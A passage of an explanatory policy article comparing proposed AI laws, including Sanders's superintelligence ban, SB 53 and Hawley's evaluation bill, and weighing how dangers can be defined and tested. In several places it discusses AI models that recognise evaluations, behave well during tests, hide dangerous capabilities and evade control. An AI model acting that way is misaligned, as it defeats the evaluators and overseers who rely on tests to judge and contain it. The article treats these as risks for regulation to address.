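Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committees, and neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November's elections, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, called for a pause and a ban on the new Congress's first day. The bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January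 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto them. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

### What a court or an auditor could test

| Text | Harm that counts | Causes it names | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Three pathways | Companies publish plans and report incidents |
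| EU AI Act and its Code | Significant impact on the EU market | Four risks, plus any others that companies find | Companies assess and reduce the risks |
| The 2022 US Act | Extinction, or a global setback to civilisation | Five specific threats and "emerging technologies" | The government assesses and plans |
| Sanders's bill | None has to occur | Superintelligence and six precursor traits | Nobody may build or own the system |

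The case for listing pathways is that each one can be tested for. An auditor can check whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent or can break into a protected network. Murder, extortion and theft already have legal definitions. A company can find out in advance what the law requires, and officials can tell whether it has complied. Newport's definition of a dangerous agent had the same appeal.

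The International AI Safety Report warned that such tests could miss dangerous capabilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This is a bigger problem for loss of control than for weapons, because a model that intended to escape would have a reason to behave well during tests.

The objection to closed lists is that they contain only the dangers their drafters thought of. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's chess argument expects a superintelligence to win by a method nobody predicted, and will find a list of predicted methods nearly worthless. California's third pathway partly answers this objection. It describes a model evading control and leaves open what the model does next, so an unforeseen weapon would count as long as the harm came in a single incident. A closed list can therefore cover unknown methods if one of its entries is broad enough. It is much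 worse at covering slow harm, and harm that obedient systems do for their owners in ways the drafters missed.

A ban on the technology covers all these methods, provided the system qualifies as superintelligent. It also applies before anyone is hurt, which is essential if people might not recover from the first failure. OpenAI's Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who endorsed Sanders's bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone who reasons this way would think it too late to act once a pathway is clear enough to put in a statute.

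It is hard to decide which systems qualify. If officials test a system on 100 kinds of cognitive task and it beats people at 55, it exceeds humans in most domains. If they then add 20 tasks at which it does badly, it beats people at 55 out of 120, or 46%, and becomes legal again without having changed. Officials would also have to decide whether it must beat an average person, the best expert or a whole research team. The count is also a poor guide to danger, since a system that was better than people only at virology, hacking and persuasion could be more threatening than one that excelled at 60 harmless subjects. The test of power measures the right thing, but nobody could safely run it, which is also a drawback of the MIRI definition.

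Prosecutors would therefore rely on the precursor traits, which are also loosely worded. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's use in research explained most of the acceleration. If AI accounted for more than half of the increase, progress without it would have been less than 1.5 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied the rate by between 1.33 and 2. It is unclear whether either figure means "greatly accelerate", and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

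Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors say today's models can automate AI research and hack into computers. The sponsors would probably not dispute this, since Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including AI developing new AI. But the objection does identify a problem with the bill's name. Voters who support a ban on superintelligence may be thinking of future systems, when they would be supporting prison sentences for people who possess some existing ones.

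The pause would be the easiest part to enforce, since inspectors can estimate how many operations a company used. It would also be the crudest, because it would stop a model of that size built for cancer research but allow a smaller one that is good at designing viruses.

Congress could instead have specialists examine individual systems. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Department of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Evaluators could look for dangers that no statute had listed, and could assess a virology model by its abilities in virology. They would still need to know which dangers to look for, and a model that recognised the evaluation might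 hide those dangers.
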